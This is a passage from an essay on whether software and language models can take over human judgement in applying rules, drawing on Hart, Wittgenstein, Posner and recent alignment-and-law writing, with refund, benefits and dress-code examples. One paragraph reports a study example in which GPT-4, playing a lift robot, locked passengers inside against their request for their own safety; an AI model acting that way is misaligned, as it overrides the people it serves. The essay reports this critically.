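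The draft also leaves a gap. The ICO suggests that software may not be making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person set, such as a shop's system that rejects certain payment cards. That reasoning is sensible for payment cards, but a benefits office could use it too. If the office programmed its software to reject every claim that arrived after a deadline, it could argue that it made the decision when it set the deadline. A claimant who was in hospital that week would then have no right under these provisions to ask a person for an exception.

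## How much judgement can be encoded

A claimant who missed a deadline because she was in hospital would have less need of a human reviewer if the software could recognise a good excuse. Its designers could list hospital stays as an exception, then add funerals, floods and postal strikes, but sooner or later somebody would have a good excuse that wasn't on the list. This suggests a general argument that software can never take over all the judgement people use in applying rules:

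1. Nobody can list in advance all the grounds for a good exception.
2. A policy-applying system can use only what its policy text, labels and training contain.
3. The system will therefore misjudge some cases that a person would judge well.

The argument works against a program that follows a fixed list. It is much weaker against a trained model. Even where its conclusion is true, people may make more mistakes than the software.

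### Exceptions that nobody listed

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart explains why lawmakers cannot settle every case beforehand. They don't know what combinations of circumstances will arise, and they haven't decided what they want in circumstances they never imagined. A council that bans vehicles from a park because it values quiet over motor cars has not decided whether quiet also matters more than children's pleasure in electric toy cars, so even a very careful drafter would have no decision to write down.

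How much this matters depends on the activity. Hart observes that the law can use a rule for killing, because very few circumstances change how people regard a killing, and those that do, such as self-defence, are easy to describe. For carelessness it uses a standard of reasonable care, because sensible precautions vary widely with the situation. Refund requests vary too, but the same problems keep coming back. Suppose a shop gets 10,000 requests a month, 500 of them deserve an exception, and 450 of those involve one of a dozen familiar problems, such as a parcel that the courier delivered late. Once the shop adds those dozen problems to its policy, only 50 requests a month, or 0.5% of the total, need an exception that the policy doesn't list.

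The policy can allow for those 50 without describing them. He and colleagues point to the absurdity doctrine, under which an American court may disregard or modify a provision if applying it would produce a result no reasonable person could endorse. In Hart's more everyday example, someone breaks a promise to visit a friend because another person is dangerously ill. Everyone accepts the excuse, yet there is still a rule about keeping promises. As Hart puts it, "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." A shop could end its returns policy with such a clause. The model would then have to recognise absurd refusals, and the shop would have to test how well it did so.

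Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, argues that Hart's case for judicial discretion is mainly a policy argument about how judges should apply rules and does not rest on the nature of language. On this reading, Hart gives lawmakers a good reason to leave some questions open until a real case raises them, but this does not by itself show that only a person can answer them.

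### Learning more than the examples

Trained models can act on grounds that nobody has spelled out. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on decisions about a single scenario, such as buying flour, also brought its decisions about loans and pizza closer to people's. A system is still limited to what it can work out from its training and the case in front of it, as a clerk is. The claim that a system can use only what its text, labels and training "contain" is true only in this broader sense.

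People also learn rules from a limited number of examples. Hart imagines a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch how to behave. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand his father used or where he put the hat. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein writes that some teaching "points beyond" its examples, and that a teacher who gives examples and practice need not be holding back a fuller understanding. An experienced refund agent who trains a newcomer on fifty old claims may likewise have no further rule to pass on.

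The boy gets the point because he already knows roughly what adults care about in a church. A simple classifier has no such background, so it might classify anything with four wheels as a vehicle. Language models have picked up a lot of this background from text, though how much is disputed. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) called people's ability to judge cases they have never seen one of the most remarkable features of the moral mind, and found the AI tools of the time lacking. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues still thought in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) that AI systems could not effectively make the complex normative judgements needed to reason from precedent, but they expected the systems to improve. Both assessments apply to the software available at the time, and a better model could overturn them.

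### Whose mistakes are worse

People misjudge unfamiliar cases too. The federal judges who had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law reached the legally correct answer only about half the time. An organisation deciding between people and software therefore has to compare how often each makes mistakes.

Suppose a shop collects 1,000 unusual claims, and a panel of senior agents, with all the facts and plenty of time, works out the right answers. The shop's ordinary agents had got 150 claims wrong and its software 120, including 60 that both got wrong. As the argument predicts, the software got 60 claims wrong that the agents got right, but the agents got 90 wrong that the software got right. The shop would therefore make fewer mistakes by using the software.

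Real figures could go either way, and they are hard to collect. If 0.5% of requests need an unlisted exception, a random sample of 400 will include about two such requests. Software could get both wrong and still score 99% on the sample. The shop would have to seek out unusual claims, for instance by going through appeals and asking agents which cases they remember. It would also have to check whom the mistakes affect, since the software's 120 errors might all fall on customers with the same problem.

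The argument therefore shows only that software will sometimes be wrong where a person would have been right. Four other arguments are more serious objections to encoding judgement.

### Clarifications that need clarifying

A company can clarify its policy when a case is unclear, but the clarification may be unclear too. Say the shirt company decides that "original condition" covers damage during delivery. A courier then leaves a parcel with a neighbour, whose dog tears the shirt. To settle whether delivery was over by then, the company adds that delivery ends when the customer receives the parcel. But it's still unclear whether a customer has received a parcel that a flatmate signed for. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, warns that legal codes could expand forever, as definitions and exceptions need definitions and exceptions of their own. Instructions for reading the policy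 won't stop this. Hart points out that canons of interpretation are themselves general rules in general words, so they can reduce doubt but not remove it.

Wittgenstein's version of the problem applies even to the clear cases. If people must interpret a rule before they can follow it, and any action fits the rule on some interpretation, then nothing they do could break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives Saul Kripke's example. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past sums fit both rules. Appealing to a more general rule for adding doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too.

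Something like the sceptic's suggestion, which Kripke agrees is crazy, can happen when a company tests software. Two models could agree on 500 test claims and still have learned different rules. If every shirt in the test cost less than $100, one model might have learned to refund damaged shirts and the other to refund only cheap damaged shirts, and nobody would notice the difference until a customer returned an expensive damaged shirt.

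*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) argues that an advanced machine may find valid readings of a rule that its makers would never approve of. In an example from He et al., GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift. It had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger mentioned a deadly virus and a government order to stay indoors, and then a couple got in and asked for the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and locked the couple in for their own safety. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might now do more harm than good.

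The regress, however, applies to people as much as to software, so it can't show that software in particular is unable to follow rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Paul Boghossian's observation that the sceptical argument applies to anything that has content, "whether it was mental or not". If the argument showed that a model cannot follow a returns policy, it would show that human refund agents can't either.

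Wittgenstein himself thought the paradox rested on a misunderstanding. He says there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show it in what they do. A walker goes the way a signpost points because she has learned to and there is a custom of using signposts. If someone keeps asking why, she eventually runs out of reasons and can only say, "This is simply what I do."

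If rule-following rests on shared practice, a company can teach a model some of that practice through people's decisions, and correct the model when it makes mistakes. Better data and models can therefore deal with most of this problem, although a longer policy text can't do it alone. A philosopher might still deny that the model is really following the rule, because training explains only what causes its answers, but a customer with a torn shirt has little reason to care about that. Training can't supply an answer where the agents themselves decide differently, as they may well do over the neighbour's dog, so someone with authority at the company has to choose one.

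### Comparing models with judges

Courts have long faced such questions, and some legal scholars now compare their work with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that the two fields have the same structure, because a judge with precedents and a model with training data must both decide new cases that the past doesn't settle.

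Caputo draws on two rival theories of judging. Ronald Dworkin thought that a judge should look for readings of the law that fit past decisions, then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo likens the search for fit to a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. The moral choice resembles Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to critique and revise its own answers according to written principles. Cass Sunstein thought that judges mostly reason by analogy between cases, and that people can agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons for it. Some alignment researchers similarly collect decided cases to guide a model.

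Caputo suggests combining the two. When members of the public choose a principle for a model to follow, a language model would generate cases and ask them how the principle applies. At the shirt company, one manager might want to refund the torn shirt out of fairness and another to protect the brand. The company could record the refund as a fixed point without settling their disagreement about the reason. Caputo's earlier paper acknowledges that a model asked for illustrations may produce mostly typical ones. The company needs unusual cases like the neighbour's dog, but it might get forty shirts with a missing button. The paper also did not test the idea.

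Cases also leave room for doubt. Hart notes that a later court can avoid a precedent by finding a relevant difference, and that nobody can list every possible difference in advance.

The analogy between judges and models is weakest on what happens after a decision. A judge's ruling can become a precedent that other courts follow, distinguish or overrule, whereas a model's verdict normally leaves the model unchanged unless its developer has built a way to feed decisions back. He and colleagues similarly complain that training on written principles has no equivalent of the appeal courts that oversee how judges interpret the law. Borrowing a judge's methods of reasoning without those courts would leave out much of what constrains judges.

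### Facts that never reach the record

A benefits office sends a man three letters and he answers none of them. When he finally comes in, the clerk hands him a form. He says he has forgotten his glasses and asks her to read it out. She has heard this before and guesses that he can't read. He probably wouldn't have explained that in writing. She excuses the delay without mentioning her guess in his file.

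Software that sees only the file can't distinguish him from someone who ignored the letters. Suppose the office has 100 files exactly like his, 20 from people who cannot read and 80 from people who couldn't be bothered to reply. If the software refuses all 100, it gets 20 wrong. If it excuses a share r of them at random, the expected number of errors is

80r + 20(1 − r) = 20 + 60r

which is worse whenever r is above zero. A more capable model would do no better, because the files are identical.

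The missing fact also spoils the training data, because the records show that clerks excused some late claims and refused others, but not why. If clerks excused people who had trouble reading, and more of those people live in one district, a model trained on the records may learn to be lenient towards claims from that district's postcode. Posner describes the same problem in the courts when he complains that judicial opinions leave out judges' real motives.

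But the clerk knew more than the software only because she met the man. A colleague deciding from the file would have lacked the same facts. Software could also collect more facts by phoning people who don't answer letters or asking an open question about why a claim was late, and a better model would ask better questions. Most missing facts are therefore a data problem, which an office can reduce by changing what it asks and whom it lets people talk to.

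Some facts, however, perhaps ought to stay out of the record. The man might confide in a clerk but not in a system that stores his answer and could pass it to another department. To consider such facts, the office needs someone who can listen in confidence and excuse him without writing down the reason. This is a choice about the institution, and the drawback is that nobody can check an unrecorded reason. Florida's highway patrol officers also kept their reasons to themselves.

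### Norms that change through enforcement

Suppose an office dress code requires "professional" clothes. In 2005 managers send home anyone wearing trainers. Then a few managers let a smart pair pass, others copy them, and by 2025 hardly anyone at the company thinks trainers are unprofessional. Nobody has edited the code, but the managers have changed what it requires, partly by how they enforced it.

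In Hart's toy car example, an official facing an unforeseen case has to choose between quiet and the children's pleasure, and the choice makes the rule's aim more definite. Some scholars want judges to consider later social change too. He et al. cite William Eskridge, who argued in 1987 that courts should interpret statutes "dynamically", in light of present social, political and legal conditions.

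If software trained on the managers' decisions from 2005 had judged every outfit since then, it would have gone on rejecting trainers, and employees would have stopped wearing them. The records would show almost perfect compliance, so anyone who retrained the software on them would find no sign that opinion had changed. Vague principles carry a similar risk. Caputo quotes researchers on Constitutional AI who warn that a model's understanding of "good for humanity" will be "culture-bound" and will probably vary by language and era.

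Software does have an advantage here, because a company can edit a prompt in a minute, while 200 managers may take years to drop a habit. Courts can also be slow to change. According to Hart, English precedents have produced many rules so settled that only a statute can now alter them. Change through enforcement isn't always welcome, either. The managers might instead have become stricter about women's clothes, and Schauer would ask who gave them the authority to rewrite the dress code in either direction.

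Somebody still has to notice that the prompt needs editing. In the past, the evidence that a change was needed came from disagreements among managers. Two hundred managers try out many slightly different readings of "professional", while one model applies a single reading to everybody. Better data would help, but only if people keep making their own decisions for the company to collect. Like the volunteer moderators, managers could judge a sample of cases without seeing the software's verdict, if the company told them they needn't follow past practice.

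A better model might detect the change in what people write about office clothes and suggest a new interpretation of the rule. That would be useful, but the company would still have to decide who may approve the suggestion, because a model that adopted it without approval would be making policy.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Suppose a model can predict a benefits tribunal's decisions with 99% accuracy, and the government proposes to save money by using the predictions instead. One objection is that, however accurate the predictions are, a claimant is owed a decision by someone who can give reasons, listen to a challenge, change the result and take the blame if it was wrong.

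In Hart's example of the scorer, a player who says that a run counts is applying the scoring rule, not predicting what the scorer will say. A tribunal member likewise can't decide a claim by predicting what the tribunal will do, because its decision depends on hers. She has to work out what the law requires. A claimant who is told that he would probably have lost learns how tribunals tend to decide, but not why his claim should fail.

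In his lecture, Posner said he did not want a language model to decide evenly balanced cases. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he would rather have a person "flip the coin so we can argue about it". A judge's coin toss is no more accurate than a model's, but people can criticise the judge, a higher court can reverse the ruling, and a legislature can change the law in response. Posner described judges as part of an "enormously complex institutional structure" that would be difficult to reproduce artificially.

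He also objected that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. This is a weaker argument for preferring human judges, because the defendant's character affected the decisions of judges in the war crimes experiment, yet they never mentioned it in their reasons. People can hold a judge to her stated reasons without knowing her motives, and they could likewise hold whoever is responsible for a model to the reasons it gives.

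Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, extend the objection to judges who ask a language model what a legal text means. Posner's lecture described one such case, in which a federal appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Supporters hope that models can show how ordinary people understand a word, leaving less to the judge's own preferences. Pruss and Allen reply that applying a legal term always involves a judgement about what ought to happen, and that crowdsourced meaning has no democratic legitimacy. On their view, a model that captured ordinary usage perfectly would only make the problem plainer, because nobody gave ordinary usage the authority to decide cases. This argument is convincing if the judge simply adopts the model's answer, but less so if the judge treats the answer as one piece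 of evidence, discloses it and gives separate reasons for the ruling. The trampoline judge disclosed the model's answer, and the question turned out not to determine the outcome.

An organisation can answer for its software much as an employer answers for its staff, and this is the best reply to the demand for an answerable person. Garfield Heights did so when it refunded drivers whom its cameras had ticketed below the threshold it had announced. Those drivers didn't need an official to think personally about the 10-mile-per-hour threshold. The reply works less well when someone asks for an exception. A claimant who says her case is different wants somebody to consider the difference, and a manager who can say only that the system performs well on average hasn't considered it.

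Insisting on a human decision can also do harm. If officials wrongly refuse 60 claimants in every 1,000 and software wrongly refuses 40, using officials means 20 more people lose money they were entitled to. Those people might reasonably prefer the software. Posner's remark is easier to accept because it concerns close calls, where neither answer is clearly better and a human decision has little downside except taking longer. An office following his advice would first have to find the close calls, and a model's confidence is an unreliable guide to them.

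Only institutions can make someone answerable for a decision, because neither data nor a better model can give anyone authority or responsibility. An agency has to appoint an official, show her the facts and let her change the result. It also needs a way for her ruling to affect later cases, or it will repeat the mistake of the Australian department that accepted its tribunal's decisions one at a time and kept sending the same letters.
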